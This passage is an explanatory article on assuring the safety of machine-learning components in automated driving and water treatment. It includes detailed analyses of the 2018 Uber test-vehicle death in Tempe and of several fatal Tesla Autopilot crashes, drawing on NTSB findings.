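# Safety assurance of machine learning in driving and municipal water systems

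## What safety assurance requires and what learned components change

Safety assurance is the work of producing and judging evidence that a system's risk is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers do this for aircraft, railway signals, cars and water treatment plants, and until recently they did it almost entirely for systems whose behaviour someone had specified in advance. In machine learning, developers collect examples, and a training algorithm adjusts a model's numerical parameters until its outputs fit the examples. A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from data rather than from an engineer's rules.

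Carmakers and water utilities both use learned components, and in both sectors a failure can hurt people who never chose to rely on them. The US National Academies' consensus study *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) includes both in its list of safety-critical systems.

### From hazards to checks

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a car that fails to brake for someone in the road or a treatment plant that lets pathogens through its filters. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. Residual risk is the risk that remains once every safeguard is in place, and a system counts as safe when its residual risk is below the level society will tolerate. That level depends on context. The National Academies committee points out that the Wright brothers accepted far more risk than anyone accepts in flying today.

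Conventional safety engineering starts from a list of hazards. Engineers estimate the likelihood and severity of each, choose safeguards, and turn every safeguard into a specification, a statement of what the system must and must not do that is precise enough to check the system against. For a pump that adds a chemical to drinking water, one hazard is an overdose when the water stops flowing but the pump does not. The specification might require the pump to stop within two seconds after the flow stops. Designers then divide that requirement among a flow sensor, a control program and a switch, and programmers write the code.

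The checks run in the opposite direction, from single parts to the whole plant. Verification means checking whether the builders met the specification, and validation means checking whether the specification was right for the job. Many industries also expect a safety case, a structured argument that ties the evidence together. After release, operators monitor the system and repeat parts of the analysis when something changes. At any point, an inspector can trace a line of code to the requirement it serves and then to the hazard that requirement addresses.

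The World Health Organization's manual on water safety plans sets out a version of this chain for water suppliers. A utility describes its system, lists hazardous events, validates its existing controls, assesses the risks, and carries out monitoring and verification (WHO, 2023).

### Where learning is used

In a car, learned components are used mainly for perception, which turns camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) signals into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where those objects will go next. Planning chooses a path and a speed, sometimes with a learned model and sometimes with conventional algorithms. Some cars offer only driver-supervised automation, which steers and controls speed while a human watches the road and is ready to take over. An automated driving system performs the whole driving task within its operational design domain, which is the set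 of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for. Once fully developed, it does this without supervision.

Water utilities use machine learning for a more scattered set of tasks. *Challenges, Methods, Data* (Vaquet, Hinder and colleagues, 2024) surveys models that forecast demand, detect leaks and contamination, and fill in for missing or faulty sensors. Models called soft sensors use continuously recorded measurements to estimate quantities that are slow or costly to measure directly. Other models recommend chemical doses, and researchers have trained controllers for pumps and for the gates that hold back stormwater. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* (2023) found that 12 of the 49 large US utilities in its random sample had used some form of AI, and that those uses were experimental, manual or partial.

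### What a learned component breaks

Suppose a hazard analysis requires a car to detect any pedestrian in its path. Nobody knows how to define "pedestrian" in terms of the numbers a camera produces, so people draw boxes around the pedestrians in a large collection of images and train a network on the result. The boxes replace the written requirement. The National Academies committee describes a learned component's specification as its set of training examples, which will always be incomplete because no one can collect every combination of inputs. Between the examples, safety depends on the network responding smoothly, so that an input between two known cases gets an answer between theirs, which some learning algorithms have trouble guaranteeing.

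Setting a chemical dose at a water treatment plant poses a narrower form of the same problem. Plants add a coagulant, which makes fine particles clump together and settle. Operators traditionally find the dose with a jar test, in which they treat samples of raw water with different amounts and see which clears best. The test is slow, and its result becomes outdated when the river changes. The review *Innovative approaches to greywater micropollutant removal* describes a neural network by J. Kim and colleagues that predicts the dose from eight inputs, including flow, temperature, acidity and turbidity (cloudiness). One version was designed to keep turbidity in the settling basin below 1.0 NTU, the standard unit. An engineer can therefore specify the desired result and measure it with an instrument after the water has settled, but no one can specify the correct dose for every combination of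 the eight inputs. With the pedestrian detector, even the result can't be measured this way, because the car has no second instrument that counts the people actually present.

Code review also fails, because a reviewer learns almost nothing from reading the millions or billions of parameters in a large vision network. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, note that a neuron lacks the clear meaning of a program variable. Software testers often measure thoroughness by the share of a program's statements that their tests have run, but the equivalent measure for neurons may be unrelated to the property being tested. Good scores can therefore conceal mistakes. Engineers found that one system for telling bears from dogs was relying on snow in the background. The National Academies committee uses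 this example to argue for tests that alter backgrounds and other irrelevant details.

Engineers also have fault models for ordinary hardware and software. These are validated theories of how parts fail, which engineers use to decide what to test. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024), the report of a week-long seminar of safety and machine-learning specialists, concluded that learned models have no such theory yet. This may be the most fundamental problem in assuring learned components, because a missing requirement or an unreadable program would matter less if engineers knew which failures to look for.

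Retraining invalidates some of the evidence developers have gathered. A programmer who changes one line of code can usually trace what depends on it, but training on new examples can shift parameters throughout a network. A correction for cyclists at night may therefore alter the response to pedestrians at noon. Developers cannot avoid this problem by freezing the model, because vehicles and behaviour absent from the training data keep appearing on the streets. The National Academies committee treats continuous retraining as a requirement for systems in such open environments. Each new version therefore needs its own argument that the old evidence still applies.

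### Proof and estimation

Formal verification is one of the two main kinds of evidence available. It is a mathematical proof that a model of a system meets a specification for every input in a stated set, including rare ones. The proof does not cover inputs outside that set, and it cannot show that the specification was worth meeting or that the model matches the physical machine. For an image network, a typical proof covers all images that differ from one photograph by less than a small amount per pixel, but not a different photograph, such as one of a pedestrian in an unusual coat.

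In the dosing example, an engineer can put a few lines of ordinary code between the network and the pump to block any recommendation outside a fixed range. It is easy to prove that this limiter works because the proof does not depend on the network's internals. *Towards Intelligent Membrane Systems*, a review of membrane treatment plants, describes dosing in these terms, with predictions turned into bounded actions and operators overseeing the larger decisions. A dose within the permitted range can still be wrong. Pedestrian detection has no equally simple limiter, but a runtime monitor, a separate check that triggers a safe response when a limit is crossed, can compare the camera's output with radar.

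Statistical risk analysis, by contrast, estimates how often harm will occur from a sample of tests, simulations or operation. Bensalem and colleagues give the quantity at stake for a classifier:

probability of failure = sum over all inputs *x* of [probability of meeting *x*] × [1 if the component errs on *x*, otherwise 0]

A component's overall error rate depends on how often each condition occurs in the world and how often the component fails in that condition. Suppose a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 by day and 1 in 50 at night. If 5% of its encounters happen at night, it misses about 2 in 1,000 overall. If the same detector is used in a service where 40% of encounters happen at night, it misses nearly 9 in 1,000, although nothing inside it has changed. This difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of use is called distribution shift. Ordinary training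 makes its effect worse, because minimising average error favours fewer mistakes on common cases even when that means more on rare ones.

An estimate can cover the whole system in real conditions, including causes of failure that nobody thought to specify, but it cannot rule any failure out. It needs very large samples when the harm is rare, and it applies only to the version tested. Participants in the seminar that Troubitsyna and colleagues report had seen companies base their confidence on miles driven without a crash. They objected that the calculation assumes the software never changes during those miles, and that a manufacturer can always argue that the next build has fixed the cause of a particular crash.

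A good track record can be misleading in water systems too. *Unveiling the immoral ramp feature of dissolved oxygen signals* re-examined a soft sensor that relied on a ramp shape in the oxygen signal and had already succeeded in the laboratory and in a real application. A mathematical analysis of the process showed that the sensor could still make false predictions, and identified operating conditions under which the ramp would be a reliable sign.

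### Standards and the gap in practice

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) addresses malfunctions and inadequate performance in separate car standards. ISO 26262 (2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems, such as a broken camera connection. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the specification was incomplete or the function performs too poorly for the situation. This includes a camera and network that work exactly as built but still miss a pedestrian in low sun. Much of the trouble with learned components is of this second kind. A newer ISO document, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals with AI in vehicles directly. None of these documents settles how much residual risk is acceptable, and the specialists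 at the seminar complained that the car industry still had no guidance on how safe is safe enough.

The National Academies committee uses image classification to show how far machine learning is from safety engineering. The best classifier it cites correctly labels 97.0% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection, whereas a common baseline for a safety-critical system is one error in a billion. The comparison is loose, since a car sees a pedestrian in many successive frames and often through several sensors. But errors in successive frames are not independent, because whatever hides a person in one frame usually hides them in the next. If they were independent, a classifier with a 3% error rate would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong in six frames in a row.

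The committee concludes that better learning alone will not close the gap and that engineers must design systems that stay safe when a component makes a mistake. They can add different sensors, or have the component report its uncertainty so that the car slows down when it cannot identify an object. The reported uncertainty has to be accurate, so answers given with 99% confidence should be right 99% of the time. Some assumptions behind such designs cannot be tested before deployment, such as the assumption that the unfamiliar objects used in testing resemble those the car will later encounter.

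Part of the gap is between two professions. The National Academies committee found minimal contact between machine-learning researchers, who mostly improve the scores of isolated components, and safety engineers, whose standards mostly assume a written specification. The committee assessed practice as of the end of 2024. More than a year later, the think tank New Lines Institute (2026) still judged machine learning difficult or impossible to integrate into safety-critical applications.

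### How harm differs on the road and in the water supply

A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second, so a perception error can injure someone before anyone has time to review it. A poor coagulant dose takes hours to pass through settling basins, filters and storage. A crash usually harms those in and around a few vehicles, although a flaw in shared software is present in every car of a fleet. A water treatment failure can expose more people than a crash because one plant may supply a whole city. Vaquet and colleagues warn that contaminated water can spread over large areas and threaten the health of many people.

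Crashes are also easier to detect than water contamination. Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and the National Academies committee counted more than 3,000 reports. Contaminated water can look and taste normal, laboratory cultures for bacteria take about a day, and people who fall ill may never link their illness to tap water. Utilities therefore monitor indirect measures of risk, such as turbidity and chlorine levels, and the safety argument depends on how well these track the actual danger.

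Water systems have better fallbacks than cars, at least in principle. An operator can reject a recommended dose, run a jar test, return to the old control rule or draw on stored treated water. The learned controller in *Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Supervisory Control of a Full-Scale Anaerobic Digestion Facility*, a study of a wastewater plant, advises operators and leaves the existing controls in place. A driver supervising a car may have only a second or two to notice and correct an error, and a car without a driver must brake or pull over, which is itself hazardous on a fast road. A water operator has hours to respond, but that time helps little if the instruments don't show the problem.

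## The Uber test-vehicle death in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 under computer control struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with an automated driving system that was still in development. An employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning blame, obtained the car's recordings. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds in enough detail to distinguish the system's errors in identifying what it had detected from the design rules that made those errors fatal.

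### From detection to impact

The car carried a lidar, eight radars and a set of cameras. Its software combined their signals and labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It predicted each object's path from its tracking history, meaning its previously detected positions, and a goal typical of its class, such as driving along the lane. The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as standing still.

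The SUV was traveling in the right-hand lane at just under the 45 mph (72 km/h) limit. Herzberg was walking from the median on the SUV's left, across the left lane and into its path. An abridged version of the NTSB timeline follows.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
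| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's lane |
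| 0.02 | 39.0 | No change | Operator turns the wheel |

Every time the label changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history. With no earlier positions to compare, it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. When a label lasted a little longer, the software had a short history again, but it also applied the goal for that label, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a lane was to travel along the lane. Neither method predicted that the object would cross the road. The sensors had been detecting Herzberg for more than five seconds, and her successive positions would have shown something crossing towards the SUV's lane.

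At 1.5 seconds before impact, the pedestrian was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer to the right of her, the direction she was walking. Within 0.3 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the system registered an emergency for the first time. The car had slowed slightly by then, but only for a right turn on its route.

The system never labelled the victim a pedestrian, and the right label would have helped only partly. The designers had not included crossing away from a crosswalk among the goals the software could assign to pedestrians. The software could still predict such a crossing from a person's measured velocity, but only if it kept the pedestrian label long enough to measure that velocity. If it had labelled her a pedestrian but kept switching to other labels, it would have failed in much the same way.

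The NTSB does not separate Uber's software into learned and hand-written parts, but it describes the history reset and the missing goal as features of the design. Uber's engineers knew that object classifiers make mistakes, yet their design discarded an object's motion history whenever its label changed. The car needed that history whether the object was a person, a bicycle or a shopping trolley.

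### The second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, above 5 m/s³. At 5 m/s³, a car takes 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to 7 m/s².

When the software detected an emergency, it withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression." During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator was supposed to take over if the danger was real. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the hazard remained after the delay and braking within the two limits could still prevent a collision, the car braked up to those limits. If braking within the limits could not prevent a collision, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had designed it not to brake hard only to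 make an unavoidable crash less severe.

Combined with the braking limits, the one-second delay made it almost certain that the car would never brake hard for a real obstacle that stayed in its lane. The SUV covered nearly 19 metres in that second, so an obstacle that already required braking beyond the limits would need even harder braking afterwards, unless it had moved out of the way.

Uber added the delay because of false alarms, in which the system registers a hazard that isn't there and the car makes an extreme manoeuvre unnecessarily. METRO Magazine, covering the NTSB's preliminary findings in 2018, reported that Uber aimed to reduce "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The concern was legitimate. If a car meets one real emergency in 10,000 miles and its software raises one false alarm every 100 miles, about 99% of its alarms are false, even if it never misses a real emergency.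 A car that brakes hard for each false alarm will eventually cause a rear-end collision. Uber's test fleet had recorded 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016. In 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car, although the NTSB does not say how many followed hard braking.

Developers can reduce false alarms by requiring more evidence before the car reacts, but the car will then react late, or not at all, to some real hazards. Better perception reduces this trade-off but does not eliminate it. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing the car's response might be technically reasonable in a system under development. It objected to combining this delay with a design that would not brake to reduce the severity of a crash, which left the operator as the only protection. By the end of the one-second delay, the software had checked the hazard and still detected a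 bicycle in the car's path, so the risk of a false alarm no longer justified withholding the brakes.

### How much braking could have done

The figures here are a calculation made for this text from the speeds in the NTSB timeline; they are not NTSB results. At 1.2 seconds before impact the SUV was moving at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s. Averaging the recorded speeds over the remaining time puts it about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. With constant deceleration,

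stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

At Uber's braking limit of 7 m/s², the braking distance is 26.6 metres, about 4 metres too long. Tempe police found that the SUV could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, about 9.0 m/s², which gives a braking distance of 20.7 metres.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before the actual impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
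| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ | about 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ (Uber's later limit) | about 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | about 18 mph |
| 9.0 m/s² at once | stops about 1.6 metres short |

The braking rows assume the SUV was not yet decelerating. It was already slowing at roughly 1 m/s² for its turn, and starting from that rate lowers the 35 mph figure to about 31 mph. Real brakes take time to reach full force, so the last row is a physical limit that the car could not have achieved. Braking would also have delayed the car's arrival, giving Herzberg more time to get clear. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have given her about 0.4 seconds more, enough to walk a little over half a metre at an ordinary pace.

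The limit on jerk, the rate at which braking could increase, mattered more than the cap on deceleration. At 5 m/s³, the car would not have reached the 7 m/s² cap in the 1.2 seconds available. Only about 3.6 metres remained when the suppression ended, and full braking from there would have cut the impact speed to about 36 mph.

The same arithmetic undermines the reliance on the operator. The car would have covered the 1.6-metre margin in the last row in 0.08 seconds, so anyone who first learned of the danger when the suppression began would have had to reach full braking within that time to stop before the collision. The design could work only if the operator had already seen the hazard herself, in which case she did not need the extra second.

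Earlier recognition would have changed much more. Under both of Uber's limits, the SUV needed about 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. At 2.5 seconds, the software had labelled Herzberg a bicycle and predicted that she would continue along the left lane. If it had predicted then that she would cross, the SUV could have stopped within both limits. Once it was too late to stop, the braking rules prevented most of the possible reduction in the severity of the impact.

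### The safeguards Uber removed

The Volvo came from the factory with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could respond to pedestrians. Uber disabled both whenever its own system was driving. According to Uber and Volvo, the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brake module could not rank competing commands.

Volvo simulated the crash with its own system active, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and angle. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before. The SUV missed her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to pass, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. Volvo's pedestrian function worked only up to 43 mph, according to the NTSB, slightly below the SUV's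 speed at that moment. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, provided better evidence by repeating the scenario on a closed course with the same model, the recorded speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without replacing all of its functions.

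Uber had also removed a human safeguard, the second operator in each test car. Until the autumn of 2017, one person watched the road while the other recorded the system's behaviour on a laptop. Uber then simplified the recording with a tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. That operator occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and nobody sat beside her to notice if she stopped watching.

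The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip on the night of the crash. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. Her last long glance down began about 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds.

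Uber prohibited operators from using their phones, and every car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. They still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. So before Uber came to rely on the operator alone, it had evidence that this main safeguard sometimes failed.

Uber's self-driving group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations had taken on that role without experience in safety management. Uber's handling of jaywalking is the clearest sign of its weak risk assessment. Its software had no goal to represent people crossing away from crosswalks, even though its trainers taught operators to look out for them and rehearsed this with motorised dummies. Operators told investigators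 that they met such pedestrians routinely.

### Probable cause and blame

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the automated system, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the decline in attention when people supervise a machine that rarely fails. It attributed all three to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The NTSB also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, as contributing factors.

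In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green finds this ranking inconsistent with the NTSB's own analysis. The agency had described people as very poor at monitoring reliable automation, and the operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Green argues that Uber put her in a situation where attention predictably fails, and that it had far more time and knowledge to prevent the crash than she did. In his view, safety agencies tend to call the last human action before a crash its cause and treat earlier decisions as background. He also objects that the listed contributing factors omit the driving system's own failures.

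The argument is weak in one respect, because research on complacency explains drifting attention better than it explains watching a television show on a prohibited phone, and the NTSB described the 26.5-second glance as deliberate. The agency also estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. That estimate is plausible, since an officer in the visibility test spotted a stand-in from 637 feet away, but it is not certain, because she was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for.

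Green is more persuasive on the case's lessons for safety assessment. Dismissing one operator does not help the next, who will face the same monotonous task, and the same problem recurs in cars sold to the public. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, came close to Green's position when he called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of Uber's actions and decisions (ISHN, *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*).

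Prosecutors originally charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. She pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, as Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reported. Under the plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

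### What Uber and the regulators changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car again carried two people, and a new camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the person driving looked away for several seconds. Uber set up a separate safety department. It moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's warning and braking systems could stay on.

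Engineers changed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere and to keep an object's history when its label changed. They also removed action suppression, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, which is encouraging but limited evidence because the cars were now driving much more slowly on one short loop.

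Uber also replayed the crash data through software from September 2018. In the simulation, the car correctly labelled Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her crossing and began to brake more than 4 seconds before the impact. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that this version contained other changes beyond those to path prediction and braking, so the replay cannot show which change mattered. It is also weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians, because many of the changes were made in response to this crash.

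The NTSB also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, to require all companies testing on public roads to submit safety self-assessments, and to evaluate them. Filing was voluntary at the time. Sixteen developers had filed by the time of the NTSB's investigation report, while California alone had issued 62 permits for testing with an operator on board. The NTSB asked Arizona to require an application with a risk-management plan and to have experts review it before granting a permit.

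Progress has been uneven. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* records that the agency closed its recommendation to the association of state motor-vehicle administrators in December 2020. In April 2024, after another developer had acquired Uber's group, the agency closed its recommendation that the group finish building a safety management system. The list gives no closing date for the recommendations to NHTSA and Arizona, and it notes that there are still no federal risk-management requirements for testing automated vehicles on public roads. NHTSA's *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2024) proposed only a voluntary framework for evaluation and oversight. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) counted one final NHTSA rule on automated vehicle technologies and observed that federal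 standards were still designed mainly around human drivers.

### Which checks could have found the faults

A proof about the classifier would probably not have helped, because such proofs cover small changes to a given input, and Herzberg's position relative to the sensors changed continuously for five seconds. A proof about the braking logic might even have succeeded, because the car did what its designers had specified. It withheld braking for one second, calculated that it could not avoid the crash within its limits, and sounded the alert. None of its sensors or systems reported a failure. ISO 21448 addresses this kind of hazard. A proof about driving decisions that assumes correct perception would not have revealed the problem either, because the predicted path was wrong.

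Formal methods could have had a narrower use in checking the tracking code. If engineers had thought to require that the code keep an object's measured motion whenever its label changed, they could have checked that it did so without proving anything about a neural network.

A system-level hazard analysis had the best chance of finding these problems. Analysts who asked what happens when a pedestrian crosses midblock would have found that the software assigned such a pedestrian no crossing goal. Asking what happens if the operator is looking away when the software begins suppressing braking would have shown that nothing else could stop the car, because Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking and removed the second operator. The reset of an object's tracking history is harder to find this way because it depends on a detail of the software, although "what if the label is wrong,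 or keeps changing?" is an obvious question about any classifier. Hindsight makes these problems look easier to find than they were, except for jaywalking, which Uber's own trainers had already identified.

More test miles would have been a slow and costly way to learn the same things. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash, or about 560,000 miles if every run covered the full 11.2-mile loop. None of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involved a test car hitting a pedestrian. Attentive operators also keep such software faults out of the crash count, because braking for a jaywalker prevents the collision that would have exposed them. The recordings from those miles were potentially more useful than the mileage total, because engineers could have searched them for objects whose labels kept changing and compared each object's predicted path with its actual path,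 without waiting for a collision.

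## Deaths in Tesla cars under driver-supervised automation

Tesla asks its customers to watch the road in their own cars, a job Uber paid its operator to do. Tesla's Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows for vehicles ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, classifies this kind of driver-supervised automation as Level 2.

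### Williston: a truck across the road

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S struck the side of a semitrailer near Williston, Florida, at 74 mph (119 km/h). The truck was turning left across a four-lane highway. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off the roof and killed the driver, a 40-year-old man.

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) found no record that the car had detected the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. Autopilot did not slow the car, the collision warning did not sound, and the emergency brakes did not come on. Nothing had malfunctioned; Tesla had designed the warning and braking systems for vehicles ahead in the same lane. After the crash, NHTSA tested a Model S and a Mercedes on a track, and neither responded effectively to a vehicle crossing its path.

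The driver had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip. The car checked his engagement by measuring torque, the turning force of his hands on the steering wheel. It detected his hands seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1% of the time. It showed him seven visual warnings and sounded six chimes, but he always touched the wheel before any warning escalated to a second, louder chime. After each brief touch, the system let him resume hands-off driving.

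The Tesla driver's last action was to raise the set speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash. He did not brake or steer. Investigators found no sign of alcohol, drugs or fatigue and could not establish why he wasn't watching the road. The two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. Braking at 7 m/s² from 74 mph takes about 78 metres. To stop in time, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react must start responding about 3.9 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that either driver had enough time to prevent the crash.

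The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's "inattention due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because the design allowed the car driver to stay disengaged for a long time and to use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

Four months later Tesla shortened the hands-off time allowed before the first warning. The new limit was two minutes at highway speed with no vehicle ahead, while the old software had allowed up to five minutes in some conditions. A United Nations regulation for lane-keeping systems, adopted about then, required a warning after 15 seconds. Tesla's change might not have helped in this crash. On a later Tesla, adjusting the cruise speed restarted the hands-off timer. If the Williston car's timer worked the same way, a two-minute limit would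 have expired nine seconds after the impact.

### Mountain View: a lane that led into a barrier

On 23 March 2018, five days after the death in Tempe, a 38-year-old Apple engineer was driving to work in a Model X on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California. Ahead, a carpool lane split off to the left. A gore, a widening triangle of pavement closed to traffic, separated that lane from his and had a concrete barrier at its far end. The NTSB reconstructed the approach from the car's data.

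| Seconds before impact | Distance to barrier | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 6 | More than 560 feet | Car follows another vehicle at 64 to 66 mph |
| 5.9 | 560 feet | Autosteer turns left towards the gore, with no hands detected on the wheel |
| 3.9 | 375 feet | Car is inside the gore, no longer detects a vehicle ahead, and speeds up from 61.9 mph towards its set speed of 75 mph |
| 0 | 0 | Car strikes the barrier's crash cushion at 70.8 mph |

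Investigators could not determine exactly why Autosteer left the lane. The line on the right of the gore had faded, and Tesla's engineers thought the software had briefly lost its estimate of the lane, found a stronger line on the left of the gore, or both. The car accelerated because cruise control normally returns to the set speed when the road ahead seems clear. Two months earlier in Culver City, California, another Tesla on Autopilot had sped up when the vehicle ahead changed lanes, and hit a parked fire truck. At Mountain View, the emergency braking did not respond to the crash cushion because Tesla, like most manufacturers, had designed it mainly to recognise vehicles.

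The driver did nothing to avoid the collision. A strategy game was open in the foreground on his phone, and his data use over the previous 11.5 minutes matched online play. He was about 114 metres from the barrier 3.9 seconds before impact. Braking at 7 m/s² from 61.9 mph would have stopped the car in about 55 metres, so he had roughly two seconds to look up and start braking.

He also knew about the problem and had told a friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". The car's data showed two earlier episodes, apparently at the same place, in which Autosteer moved left and he steered back within two seconds, with his hands on the wheel both times.

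The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Autopilot steering the car into the gore because of the system's limitations, together with the driver's lack of response, which it attributed to overreliance on Autopilot and probable distraction by the game. It cited the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor. Another car had crushed the crash cushion 11 days earlier, and California's highway agencies had not replaced it. The NTSB concluded that the Tesla driver would most likely have survived if they had. Vehicles had struck the cushion at least five times in the previous three years, so human drivers also had trouble there.

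### Delray Beach and the unenforced domain

A similar crash happened almost three years after Williston, again on a road with crossing traffic, in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019. A truck pulled out of a private driveway across a highway, and a Model 3 on Autopilot went under its trailer, killing the car's driver. This time, in *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the NTSB's contributing factors included Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for and NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking that manufacturers did so.

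Tesla's owner's manual for the Williston car restricted Autosteer to "highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver". Vehicles enter and leave a limited-access road only by ramps, so there should be no cross traffic. But drivers could switch Autopilot on wherever the car detected lane markings.

The car already had map data that Tesla could have used to keep Autopilot off roads with cross traffic, but Tesla used it to cap Autopilot's speed instead. The software classed the two-lane road on which the Williston trip began as "non-preferred" and capped the speed there at 5 mph above the limit. It classed the highway where the crash happened as "preferred" and allowed up to 90 mph, although that road had intersections and driveways.

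Tesla told the NTSB that operational design limits do not apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where its use is acceptable. This fits the definition of Level 2, which leaves responsibility with the driver, but it is a weak safety argument because owners cannot easily see the limitation they are supposed to manage. A driver who has crossed a hundred intersections on Autopilot without meeting a turning truck does not know from that experience whether the car would brake for one. Christopher Hart, an NTSB board member, said that the road at Williston was arguably a "highway", that few owners read manuals, and that the name "Autopilot" might lead the public to think they need not pay attention.

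Restricting Autopilot by road type would probably have prevented its use at Williston and Delray Beach, but it would not have done so at Mountain View, where the crash happened on a divided highway of the kind Tesla recommended. Tesla also told drivers not to use Autosteer where lane markings were faded or ambiguous, but enforcing that condition is much harder than checking the road type on a map. The software would have to detect that its reading of the lane was unreliable, and at Mountain View it gave no alert. In June 2018 Tesla added an immediate hands-on alert for unusual lane lines. The NTSB could not say whether this alert would have prevented the Mountain View crash.

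### Why a better system can get a worse supervisor

The safety argument for Level 2 automation needs the driver to catch what the system misses. In simplified form,

rate of uncorrected errors = rate of system errors × share of errors the driver misses

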